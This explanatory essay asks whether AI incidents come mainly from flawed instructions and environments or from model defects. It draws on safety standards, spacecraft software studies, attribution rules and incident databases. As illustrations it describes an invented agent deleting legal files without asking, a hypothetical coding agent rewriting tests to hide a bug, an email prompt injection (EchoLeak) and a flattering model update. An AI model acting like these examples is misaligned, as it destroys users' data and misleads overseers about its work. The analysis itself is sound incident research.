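# Are AI Incidents Mostly Specification and Environment Failures or Model Defects?

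## The three kinds of cause and where the question comes from

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Investigators usually find that several things went wrong together. For example, the instructions had a gap, a tool had stopped working, and the system made a decision that a careful person would not have made. Safety engineers have argued for decades that accidents involving computers come mostly from what people asked the machine to do and where they put it, and much less often from the machine breaking down. It is less clear whether this holds for systems built on trained models, such as self-driving cars and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools). The answer matters to developers, who have to choose between writing better instructions, building safer surroundings and training better models.

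In an invented case, an accounting firm gives an AI agent access to its shared drive and the instruction "clean up old files". The agent sorts the drive by date, deletes every file that nobody has opened for two years and reports that it has freed 300 gigabytes. The deleted files include signed client contracts from a folder named "Keep (legal)". The firm's backup service should have kept copies, but it had stopped a month earlier when someone changed a password, and the agent's notes on the system still listed it as running.

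The incident had three contributing causes, meaning conditions without which it would not have happened or would have done less harm. The partner's instruction did not define "old", the backup did not work, and the agent deleted the folder without checking with anyone, despite its name. A better instruction or a more careful agent would have prevented the deletion, and a working backup would have restored the contracts by lunchtime.

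### Definitions, with their awkward cases

A specification failure is a requirement, limit or instruction that was missing, ambiguous or wrong, so that a system could do everything specified and still cause harm. A requirement is a statement of what a system must do or must never do, which its builders write down beforehand and test against afterwards. In a clear case of specification failure, a clinic tells a booking agent to fill every appointment slot and gives no rule about holding some back for emergencies. The agent fills every slot, and a patient with chest pains cannot get one. "Clean up old files" is a borderline case, because no instruction lists everything it excludes, and an office junior given the same four words would probably have left the contracts alone. It is debatable whether a gap that ordinary competence would fill counts as a specification failure.

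An environment failure is caused by conditions in deployment, testing or training that differed from what the designers assumed. If a warehouse owner has the floor recoated with something slicker and tells nobody, and a robot that had always braked in time slides into a rack, few people would blame the robot or its instructions. But suppose the robot delivers parcels in a city where it snows every winter, and it skids on the first snowy day. The designers had assumed bare pavement, so the conditions again differed from the assumption. But anyone could have corrected that assumption by checking weather records, so the failure begins to look like a missing requirement.

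A model defect is a failure by the trained model when the instructions were adequate and the conditions were as assumed. It can also be a failure that a competent and careful agent would have avoided despite flawed instructions or conditions. If the firm's agent had been told to empty one named folder and had emptied the one beside it, with every tool working, that would be a plain defect. Deleting "Keep (legal)" on a vague instruction is a defect only by the second standard, and people can disagree about how careful an agent ought to be. They will expect more of a system that can read folder names and ask questions than of a script that compares dates.

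One incident can belong to all of these categories, as the deleted contracts show. People can also stretch the term "specification" to cover every model defect. Developers train a model towards some goal, so any defect can be described as a badly specified training goal. That is a real finding when somebody shows which goal or which data produced the behaviour. But if we assume it in every case, the claim that most incidents are specification failures becomes true by definition, and no evidence could count against it.

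### What designers assume about the world

To decide that conditions "differed from what the designers assumed", an investigator needs some record of the assumptions. Makers of automated vehicles record theirs as an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they designed the vehicle to work, such as motorways in dry weather below 100 km/h. If a vehicle whose domain excludes fog crashes in fog, an investigator would examine the conditions and why the vehicle was still driving itself. A crash on a clear, dry motorway suggests a fault in the vehicle. AI agents rarely come with such a document. The accounting firm's agent had no written statement that it should delete files only where a backup was running, so an investigator would have to reconstruct that assumption after the loss.

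A trained model also depends on assumptions that nobody may have written down. The training environment is the collection of data, simulations and tasks from which the model learned, and the deployment environment is where it is later used. Distribution shift is a difference between the two in what kinds of situation occur and how often. Suppose a delivery robot errs in 1 of every 1,000 situations of the kind it trained on, and 3% of the situations it meets in a new city are of a kind it never saw in training. If it fails in all of those, its error rate rises from 0.1% to about 3.1%, and no amount of testing on the old kind of situation would have revealed the problem.

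More generally, call the training distribution *P* and the deployment distribution *Q*, and score the error in each situation between 0 and 1. Training reduces the average error under *P*. The average under *Q* can exceed it by at most the total variation distance between *P* and *Q*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of situations. In the robot's case that distance is 3 percentage points, and its average error rises by nearly that much. The increase can be smaller, because a model that generalises well may handle the unfamiliar 3% perfectly. Distribution shift alone therefore doesn't identify the cause of a failure. The shift is part of the environment, but the model's inability to handle it, or to notice it and stop, may be a defect.

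Agents also depend on a harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, permissions and checks. In the invented case, the harness let the agent delete anything on the drive without confirmation. A limit was missing, so this was a specification failure. The out-of-date note about the backup also reached the agent through the harness, but it misdescribed the agent's surroundings, so it was an environment failure. Neither failure involves the trained model itself, but an outsider who sees only that "the AI deleted the contracts" can't tell either one from a model defect.

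### Parts that break and designs that are too narrow

Car engineers have turned a similar distinction into a pair of standards. The older one, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. *Driving safety forward*, a paper from BSI, the British national standards body, points out that this standard is based on the assumption that a system performing normally is acceptably safe. That is reasonable for a brake controller but not for a car that steers itself by camera, because every component may work perfectly while the car drives towards something its designers never provided for.

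ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which engineers usually call ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers that gap. It concerns hazards from "functional insufficiencies", which may lie in the specification of what the whole vehicle should do, or in the specification or performance of the electrical and electronic elements that do it. Its introduction requires the absence of unreasonable risk from both failures and insufficiencies, so it complements the older standard.

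SOE's *Safety first* describes two factory maintenance accidents that show the difference. In one, an engineer opened an interlocked gate, which should have kept the machine off, and went in, but the interlock had failed and the machine restarted. Replacing the interlock beforehand would have prevented that injury. In the other, an engineer climbed into a machine that seemed to have stopped but was in the resting part of its automatic cycle. The machine was working normally, so replacing a part would not have prevented the injury.

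ISO 21448 covers model defects as well as specification failures. A pedestrian detector that misses people in dark clothing, on a road and in light that its designers allowed for, has a performance insufficiency under the standard and a model defect in the terms used here. The standard groups this with incomplete specifications because neither involves a component breaking. For trained models, the distinction that matters is between faults in what people asked for and faults in what the model learned to do, and the standard's group includes both.

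### Where the expectation comes from

The figure that people cite most readily comes from a 1995 booklet on failures of industrial control systems, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The second edition, *Out of control* (2003), left the incident analysis unchanged. *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (Bowell, Cleland and Emmet, 2002), which outlines a project to prepare a successor to the booklet, explains that HSE assigned a primary cause to each of 34 incidents and drew a pie chart of the phases of the system's life in which those causes arose. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a trade report for facilities managers, gives the share of incidents for each phase.

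| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Share of 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

Specification is by far the largest category, but at 15 of the 34 incidents (44%) it is still less than half. If the 34 were a random sample of control-system incidents, the 95% confidence interval would be about 29% to 61%, but they were far from random. HSE meant the booklet to raise awareness and used cases in which obvious defects could have been prevented. Good teaching cases often involve a missing requirement, so the 44% may be too high. The phases also match the three kinds of cause only loosely. Some of the 20% of incidents attributed to modifications could be environment failures, because a modified plant may no longer match the one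 its designers had in mind, but a botched modification is a late design error. If all of that 20% counted as environment failures, specification and environment together would account for 64% of incidents.

The chart also uses single-cause coding, which gives each incident exactly one cause label so that the shares add up to 100%. HSE recorded secondary causes for some incidents, but they do not appear in the chart. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) studied a radiation-therapy machine that gave patients lethal overdoses, and concluded that to "attribute a single cause to an accident is usually a serious mistake". They argued that most accidents result from interactions between components and activities. A primary cause can still be a useful summary, but the shares depend on which cause is called primary.

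In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) examined the software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of Voyager and Galileo, two NASA probes to the outer planets. Of the 387 errors, 209 (87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo) were safety-related, meaning that they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz traced each one from the fault in the program to the human error that produced it, then to the flaw in the development process that made that human error likely.

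At the first step, the most common fault was software that performed a function incorrectly, which accounted for 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo. At the second step, Lutz traced most kinds of fault back to a failure to recognise or understand the requirements. Faults at the interfaces between software and the rest of the spacecraft came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between programmers and the systems engineers who knew the hardware. At the third step, missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognising requirements. Errors unrelated to safety more often originated in the design phase.

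The method revealed specification failures because it traced errors back past the faulty code to their causes. These failures happened because the programmers had incomplete information about hardware they did not control. But testers caught these errors before they could harm either probe, and the errors testers find may differ from those that cause problems later.

Nearly a decade later, Lutz and Mikulski (2002) followed up on that point in *Operational anomalies as a cause of safety-critical requirements evolution*, which examined 189 reports of the most critical anomalies on seven spacecraft after launch. Engineers responded to 44 of them by changing the flight software. In 15 cases they changed only code, in nine they fixed the logic of the design, and in 11 they added a new requirement. The remaining nine included failed patches and unclassified reports. Lutz and Mikulski found it surprising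 that the changes rarely corrected a wrong requirement. Seven of the 11 new requirements dealt with rare events, such as an overflow after both redundant units had failed. The other four made the software compensate for hardware problems, such as a damaged solar panel that could not deploy as planned.

A missing requirement is a specification failure under the definition above, so the 11 still count. But they make up a quarter of the software changes, whereas requirements and interface errors dominated in testing. Lutz and Mikulski suggest that testing had removed most of the requirements errors before launch. They also warn that engineers did not always repair the thing that broke. The solar panel problem, for example, was in the hardware but was fixed in software. Any count of fixes therefore shows where the work went, but can mislead if it is read as a count of causes.

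### Leveson's argument and a later count

Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, has made the general claim most forcefully. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, she argues that almost all software-related accidents, in aerospace and elsewhere, involve flawed requirements and misunderstandings about what the software should do. The software does what its designers intended, but what they intended is unsafe in the system as a whole. The paper draws on five losses between 1996 and 1999, of which Mars Polar Lander probably shows the mechanism best.

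The lander had a sensor in each leg to detect contact with the ground, and its software had to shut down the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown to keep the craft from tipping over. The sensors were known to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this and the programmers did not account for it. In the most likely reconstruction, the software registered the false signal as a landing and cut the engines as soon as it began using the sensor data at 40 metres, and the craft hit the surface at 22 metres per second. The sensors and the software each behaved as expected individually.

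Other cases among the five fit less neatly. A Titan rocket put a military satellite into a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong constant in a file, and no check caught it. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because a ground program used English units where the navigators needed metric ones. Whether that was a specification failure depends on which of at least three accounts one believes. The official report recommended more training for the programmers in following the interface specification. A journalist, James Oberg, reported that nobody had ever specified the units. The developers replied that the specification did require metric units, but that the conversion factor was in an equation inherited from an earlier mission, with no explanation.

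Leveson's "almost all" is therefore a stronger claim than the numbers support. It rests on long experience of accident reports, and the hard data Leveson offers for it are Lutz's, so the two are not independent evidence. One newer and broader count, Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nine in ten of them in aerospace. Two NASA teams collected every well-documented case they could find. Prokop attributed 40% of the incidents to missing code, a category that includes missing requirements and unanticipated situations, and only 16% to traditional programming errors.

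The 40% is a judgement, made in hindsight, about whether some added code could have averted the problem. Prokop doubts that the people who write requirements are responsible for every such gap. F-22 fighters ran into a software fault on crossing the international date line in 2007, and Prokop leaves open whether a requirement should have mentioned the date line or a realistic test flight should have found the problem. Prokop also classifies failures differently from Leveson. Leveson attributes the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket to specification and design errors in guidance software reused from Ariane 4, while Prokop records it as a traditional programming error, an unprotected number conversion, with no code missing.

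These studies suggest that in software people wrote by hand, ordinary programming mistakes cause a minority of serious incidents. Gaps in what the designers asked for or foresaw were the largest single group of causes in the studies that counted them. The studies do not show that these gaps cause almost all serious incidents, and the share they cause is smaller after good testing.

### Why trained models may be different

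Conventional software does what its code says. Prokop remarks that one could argue the software performed exactly as programmed in all 55 incidents, and Leveson calls software "pure design", so every error in it is a design error. An investigator can find the line of code that shut off the lander's engines, compare it with the requirement and decide which was wrong. Builders can make the same comparison before launch, which is partly why the remaining faults are so often in the requirements.

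Nobody writes the corresponding line for a trained model. Engineers choose the data, the training goal and the procedure, and the model's behaviour results from the procedure adjusting a very large set of numbers until the outputs score well. The model "performed exactly as programmed" only in the sense that it did the arithmetic correctly. That does not help the investigator of the deleted contracts, who can read every number in the model without finding a rule about folders marked "Keep". A model can depart from a good instruction, under the expected conditions, even when nothing a person wrote contains a bug. Testers catch some of these failures, but they can only sample the model's behaviour, and the failures they miss go into service. Model defects would therefore cause a larger share of incidents than programming errors did in the older studies.

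However, AI agents ought to have more specification and environment failures than the spacecraft software Lutz studied. Spacecraft engineers wrote down their requirements and argued over them for years. People give an AI agent its task in a sentence, through a harness that somebody may have built in an afternoon. An instruction as brief as "clean up old files" leaves more room for specification failures, and running the agent on systems whose condition nobody has checked leaves more room for environment failures. The older studies cannot show whether this effect is larger than the opposing one, since their cases come almost entirely from software that people wrote line by line.

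## How the rule for assigning causes changes the count

To find out which effect is larger, someone has to label the causes of incidents that involved trained models. Most of the difficulty comes from incidents with several causes. Two people labeling the same incidents can agree on every fact and still report opposite majorities if they follow different rules about which causes to count.

### Ten incidents, five rules

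Suppose a specification or environment failure alone caused three of ten incidents, a model defect alone caused two, and the other five required both. In each of those five, the specification or environment failure came first, the model then acted badly, and correcting either the failure or the model defect would have prevented the harm.

Under single-cause coding, a coder who blames the earliest cause assigns all five joint incidents to specification and environment, which then account for 80% of the ten incidents. A coder who blames the cause nearest the harm assigns the same five to the model, and the share for specification and environment falls to 30%. Counting every contributing cause gives 80% for specification and environment and 70% for the model, which add up to 150% because each joint incident is counted twice. Splitting each joint incident equally gives 55% and 45%. Counting causes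 instead of incidents gives 53% for specification and environment, or eight of the 15 causes.

None of these coders has made a mistake. If a fraction *s* of incidents had only specification or environment causes and a fraction *b* were joint, the share attributed to specification and environment can range from *s* to *s* + *b*, so the choice of rule matters more when joint incidents are common. They may well be common among serious accidents. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, attributed several disasters to a combination of many factors, each necessary but not sufficient alone.

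Weighting incidents by harm can change the result again. Suppose one of the two model-only incidents does 20 units of harm and each of the other nine incidents does 1. The model-only incidents then account for 21 of the 29 units, or 72%, although they are a fifth of the incidents.

| Rule | Specification or environment, by incidents | Model, by incidents | Specification or environment, by harm | Model, by harm |
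|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest cause | 80% | 20% | 28% | 72% |
| Cause nearest the harm | 30% | 70% | 10% | 90% |
| Every contributing cause | 80% | 70% | 28% | 90% |
| Joint incidents split equally | 55% | 45% | 19% | 81% |
| Share of all causes | 53% | 47% | 24% | 76% |

The two halves of the table differ only because of one severe incident. If it had been one of the three incidents with only a specification or environment failure, those three would have accounted for 22 of the 29 units (76%). Harm-weighted shares from small samples are therefore unstable, but an unweighted count gives a wasted afternoon the same weight as a death.

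### The rules that researchers use

*Delayed Recognition of Deterioration of Patients in General Wards*, a hospital study, lists 155 root causes for 49 unplanned admissions to intensive care. Of those causes, 70 (45%) were the natural progress of a disease, but 44 of the 49 admissions (90%) had at least one cause of that kind. Both figures are correct, but the 90% measures how often disease contributes to an admission. The 45% would fall if the analysts listed more causes of other kinds.

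Researchers who study failed agent tasks often label a single step in the trace (the full record of what the agent did) as the cause. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it two steps later, the checker's step gets the label. *DeFA* (2026) tests whether a correct alternative at a given step would have turned failure into success. When several steps qualify, an AI judge selects one by comparing how directly each explains the failure.

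These rules can help a developer find where to start debugging. They are less useful for measuring the split between specification or environment failures and model defects, because they assign blame only to steps the agents took. If the task was ambiguous, the label still goes to whichever agent first acted on the ambiguity. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) uses one dataset that labels only the earliest decisive error and another that labels a set of contributing steps, so its scoring has to account for the difference.

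Coders without a written rule may fall back on everyday intuitions about blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 people a story in which a user told an AI system to make money and the system did so by hacking bank accounts. On separate scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 on average and the user's at 42. In a second experiment, participants who read that the user had ordered the hacking rated the AI at 62 and the user at 82.

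The AI carried out the last step in both versions, so closeness to the harm can't fully explain the ratings. Participants seem to have looked for whoever chose the harmful means. A coder with the same intuition would label a vague instruction followed by a bad choice as a model defect and leave out the specification failure. When Carro and Lagnado added the system's developer to the story, the user's rating was also lower, but the AI's was not.

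### When a training failure becomes a model defect

Incidents are hardest to classify when a fault begins in training and causes harm in deployment. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on practice tasks and rewards it whenever the tests pass. In some tasks the agent can edit the test files, and it learns that changing a failing test is a quick way to earn the reward. A year later, a customer asks it to repair a payment system. The instructions are clear and the tools work, but the agent rewrites the test that would have caught an overcharging bug.

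A reviewer who starts from the training run will label this fault a specification failure, because the reward left out a limit that the developer wanted. One who starts from the customer's complaint will label it a model defect, because the request was adequate and a careful programmer would have left the test alone. Researchers can check whether the training reward caused the habit by changing the reward and seeing whether the habit disappears, but incident reports rarely contain that evidence.

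A model can also acquire a fault that nothing in training rewarded. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, November 2020) describes how this can happen. A training pipeline, the full procedure for training and validating a model, is underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data (examples not used in training). These models can behave very differently in use, though developers often treat them as interchangeable.

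For example, two models that read chest X-rays might both classify 95% of held-out images correctly. One has learned the signs of disease, while the other has learned to recognise the scanner at the hospital with the sickest patients. The developer can't tell from the test scores which is better, but only the first will keep working at a hospital with different scanners.

A 2022 paper by D'Amour and colleagues in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* distinguishes underspecification from a structural mismatch between the training problem and the real one. Google Research's plain-language summary, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, explains that behaviour in deployment can vary even between training runs after developers have dealt with the known problems. The paper gives examples from medical imaging, language processing, genomics and other fields, and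 proposes stress tests that turn the missing requirements into explicit checks. The abstract for its 2023 conference presentation says underspecification is common where developers validate mainly on data with the same distribution as the training data.

If the X-ray model's failure counted as a specification failure because a requirement was missing, every model defect would count as one too. A workable convention is to code a fault in the deployed model as a model defect, and to add a training failure as a further contributing cause only when someone has identified the reward, data or missing test that produced the fault.

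### A framework for agent incidents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a scheme that allows several causes per incident. It draws on methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the pilot's error back through supervision to company practice.

Ezell and colleagues define system factors as features of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next, including the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and the scaffolding (roughly what others call the harness). Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, such as how the user defined the task, which tools were available and what information the agent received. Cognitive errors are observable flaws in how the agent noticed things, understood them, made decisions or acted. Ezell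 and colleagues use this last term for analysis and do not assume that agents think as people do.

These categories don't match the division into specification failures, environment failures and model defects. A vague system prompt is a system factor and a vague user request is a contextual factor, but both are specification failures. A broken tool is also a contextual factor, but it is an environment failure. Anyone converting a tally under the framework into counts of specification, environment and model failures would have to go back to the incidents.

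Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the line between system and context can be unclear. An agent's reward function, for instance, is part of the system but encodes a goal that comes from the task. They advise analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a remedy. That is sensible when repairing an agent, but in a count it would make the label depend on which remedies the analyst had in mind. They also say that cognitive errors are the causes nearest to the incident but arise from system and contextual factors. If so, analysts will attribute almost every agent failure to a cognitive error if they choose the nearest cause, and almost none if they choose the earliest.

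To tell which factors were present, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and tool records. The activity logs should include the prompts, any web pages or emails the agent read, its visible reasoning and its actions. Change logs can show whether a recent update introduced the problem. Tool records should cover permissions, errors and the state of each tool before and after the incident. In the case of the deleted contracts, the tool records would show that the backup was not working, and the agent's reasoning might show whether it had noticed the folder's name. Visible reasoning is relevant to all the categories, but it does not always match the reasoning that led to the action.

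Outsiders rarely get these records. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. From public information, they could tell that the scaffolding had not filtered the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. A coder with only such information can confidently record the scaffolding failure but has to guess about the model. Chen and colleagues reviewed an older collection of 184 failed agent tasks and judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them from logs of only the agents' outputs.

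Developers may be unsure what caused an incident even with full access. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company concluded that several training changes may have caused the problem in combination, though each had looked beneficial on its own.

### Where investigators stop, and what they already know

An investigator with complete records must still decide when to stop asking why. The accounting firm's agent deleted the contracts because it did not check with anyone. Its developer may have trained it on tasks where asking questions lowered the reward. Questions may have lowered the reward because the agent's raters disliked interruptions and nobody had told them to make an exception for deletions. The investigator will record a model defect if they stop at the first answer, but a specification failure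 in training if they continue.

The facts of an incident don't determine how far back to trace its causes. Rasmussen argues in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that finding an accident's causes afterwards depends on a "pragmatic stop-rule". Lutz's study of spacecraft software shows how the choice of stopping point changes a count. The errors were mostly coding faults at the first step back and misunderstood requirements at the second.

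Investigators also know the outcome. Fischhoff found in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* that people who were told an outcome judged it to have been more likely, whether or not the report was true. They were largely unaware of this and overestimated what they would have known without being told. This hindsight bias can inflate the count on either side of the split. Once the contracts are gone, "never delete legal files" looks like an instruction the partner obviously should have given, and the folder's name looks like a warning no competent agent could miss. A coder will probably notice the missing instruction just after reading the instructions, and the folder's name just after reading the trace.

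The severity of the harm can also affect judgement. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) showed 212 people hospital incidents with the same events and investigation findings, varying only the patient's outcome. The average rating of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 out of 5 when the patient suffered little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. The effect was weaker among patient safety experts. The shift is small, and the experiment concerned hospital staff. But if coders judge an AI agent as they would an employee, they will lean towards model defects in the worst incidents, which dominate any count weighted by harm.

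### How far coders agree

Coders agree fairly well when somebody else has already identified the causes. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) tested an aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model, and found it reliable. In that study, 125 safety professionals who had attended training workshops classified 95 causal factors that the researchers gave them. Other studies found less agreement. *Letter to the Editor* (Burnham, 2017) lists possible reasons, including poor training and coders having to identify the causes before classifying them.

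Hospital data also suggest that finding causes is harder than classifying them. *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* reports agreement between coders as kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.70 for the main category of each cause but only 0.45 for the number of root causes per event. This is a reason to prefer the share of incidents with at least one cause of a given kind over that kind's share of all causes, which depends on how many causes each coder lists.

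For agent failures, Chen and colleagues measured first-round agreement with a similar statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, and found 0.72 for which component was responsible and 0.64 for which step. In *ReCast* (2026), three AI models judged 1,496 failed traces. All three chose the same root-cause step in 766 traces (51%), and 384 (26%) needed manual review. The researchers had already removed traces without a usable answer, which could have excluded runs where a broken tool stopped the agent from finishing.

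The maintainers of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, host several classification schemes because they assume that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that nobody has applied any of these schemes to the full database.

### Changing one thing

The most useful test for comparing such different evidence is to ask whether the harm would still have occurred if only one thing had been changed. If not, lawyers call that thing a "but-for" cause. An incident counts once for each kind of but-for cause it has. In the case of the deleted contracts, all three contributing causes are but-for causes if "the harm" means the permanent loss of the files.

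An AI agent may behave differently each time it runs, so the answer is often a probability. Let *p*₀ be the chance of harm with everything as it was, and *p*₁ the chance with one factor changed. The larger *p*₀ − *p*₁ is, the more that factor mattered. If the agent would delete the folder in eight runs out of ten, but in only one out of ten when told to ask first, the missing instruction raised the risk by 70 percentage points.

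Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, build this test into a proposed auditing system for groups of AI agents and robots. The system reports a cause only if replaying the events without it lowers the risk of harm by a set margin. An exact replay requires fixed model weights and a fully repeatable setup. For company-hosted models that vary from run to run, Du and Chen repeat the replay and give a confidence interval.

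Investigators have done counterfactual reruns of a few laboratory incidents, but for most incidents someone has to imagine the result. People are not very consistent at this. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, reviewers read the records of patients who had died in hospital. Their agreement was good on whether an adverse event had occurred but only fair on whether it was preventable.

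The test can also miss causes when two faults are each enough to produce the harm. Suppose a purchasing agent has no spending limit and would have ignored one anyway. Adding a limit would not prevent the overspending, and neither would substituting an agent that obeys limits, because it would have no limit to obey. Changing one thing at a time would therefore suggest that the overspending had no cause. In such cases, Du and Chen change both faults together and give each a responsibility of ½. A fault gets 1 if fixing it alone would have prevented the harm. Both faults would get 1 in each of the five joint incidents described earlier, so these degrees are not shares of a total.

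The result also depends on which alternative agent or instruction we imagine in place of the real one. A clever enough agent could have prevented almost any incident, and so could an instruction that ruled out the exact mistake. A fair comparison uses only changes that somebody could reasonably have made without knowing the outcome. The partner could have told the agent that morning to ask before deleting client files. An instruction to leave the drive alone until the backup was working again would also have saved the contracts, but nobody knew that the backup had stopped.

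## What AI incident databases and medical device reports show

Public databases of AI incidents hold more than a thousand cases, but most entries come from news stories, which seldom give enough detail to judge whether changing one thing would have prevented the harm. Several teams have still used the stories to classify causes. Medical regulators hold another large collection of reports, written mostly by manufacturers, who know more about their equipment than journalists do but also have a stake in how the reports read.

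### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, has collected cases since November 2020. Anyone can submit a news article or other public report of a harm or near miss involving an AI system, and editors review it before adding it. The database held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, and *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) counted 279 additions from the start of that year to October. The number of harmful events is higher because some entries combine many related events. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. Some were based on a single press report, and one was based on 58.

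The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that searches reputable news outlets for reports of harm. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the OECD counts only events in which harm occurred, whereas the AI Incident Database also accepts near misses. The OECD's definition covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system. An event can qualify under any of these three terms, so readers can't tell from its inclusion alone whether the harm came from how the system was developed, how people used it, or a malfunction.

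MIT's AI Incident Tracker adds labels to cases from the AI Incident Database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how a language model summarises the reports on each incident and fills in a set of fields. A second query rates the severity of the harm from a structured description alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. The tracker's three fields for causes record whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment.

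These fields do not separate specification failures, environment failures and model defects. In the invented case of the deleted contracts, the tracker would probably record that an AI was responsible, that the outcome was unintentional and that it happened after deployment. The entries would be the same whether the partner's instruction, the dead backup or the agent's carelessness was to blame.

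MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test of the labels in which two experts classified ten incidents independently and then settled their differences. On the causal fields, all the language models tested matched the settled labels more closely than the two experts had matched each other. Severity was harder for people to judge. The experts' agreement on it was only 0.31 on a form of kappa, another reason to distrust counts weighted by harm.

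In an earlier project, Mylius proposed using language models to infer the likely causes of incidents from reports, with root cause analysis methods from other branches of engineering. A language model could process every entry in the database this way, but it could also produce a plausible cause for a report that contains no evidence of one. Someone reading only the totals would not be able to tell which causes the reports supported.

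### Two codings that point in opposite directions

An early classification of incidents in the AI Incident Database seems to support the claim that specification and environment failures dominate. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classified about 100 incidents, with two people labelling each one. The database's *CSETv0* page lists the "causative factors within AI system" as specification in 45 incidents, robustness in 35, assurance in 16 and unknown in 22. An incident could have several labels. If there were exactly 100 incidents and "unknown" never accompanied another label, at least 62 of the 78 incidents with a known cause (79%) involved specification or robustness.

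CSET used "specification" for any case in which the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator truly intended. A car that drives into a pedestrian on a clear day would count, so the category includes most of what this discussion calls model defects. "Robustness" covers unsafe operation caused by the environment or the inputs, whether or not a competent system should have coped. "Assurance" means that people could not adequately monitor or control the system, which may point to a missing limit. CSET had no separate label for a model that simply performed its task badly, so its coding could not have identified such cases.

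Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, coded far more incidents and reached what looks like the opposite result. They interviewed people who build software on top of existing AI models and turned the worries of 16 of them into a list of failure types. Two of the researchers then assigned one or more types, about 1.5 on average, to each of the 874 incidents in the database as of 13 January 2025. After two rounds of 50 incidents, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.71, similar to that of the hospital coders described earlier when classifying causes.

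The last column of this table recodes their categories into the three kinds of cause.

| Failure type | Incidents | Share of 874 | Nearest kind of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable or fragile model | 440 | 50.3% | Model defect or environment failure |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 283 | 32.4% | Model defect, sometimes a missing requirement |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 270 | 30.9% | Specification or environment failure |
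| Malicious use | 242 | 27.7% | None, unless a safeguard was missing |
| Problems in fine-tuning data | 66 | 7.6% | Model defect with a known origin in training |
| Poor data management | 27 | 3.1% | Specification or environment failure |
| Private data leaking from the model | 18 | 2.1% | Model defect |
| Problems in pre-training data | 4 | 0.5% | Model defect with a known origin in training |

If we count every unreliable model as a model defect, along with harmful output, leaks and bad training data, then model defects contributed to between 50% and 93% of incidents, and specification and environment failures to between 31% and 34%. If we instead count every unreliable model as an environment failure, on the grounds that it was used in conditions its designers had not allowed for, then specification and environment failures contributed to between 50% and 84% of incidents, and model defects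 to between 32% and 42%. We can give only ranges because we don't know how often the labels overlap.

The answer depends on how we read the largest category. Gao and colleagues illustrate it with self-driving software that runs red lights or misidentifies objects. Any city driving the designers had in mind would include traffic lights, which favours the first reading, at least for that example. Misidentifying an unusual object in the road might favour the second.

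Their list, which came from developers' worries about data, model behaviour and misuse, also has no entry for a wrong or missing requirement. An incident caused by one would probably have gone under "unintended use" or "unreliable model". CSET's scheme has the opposite problem, since it puts model defects under "specification". These differences in classification probably explain more of the disagreement than any difference between the incidents.

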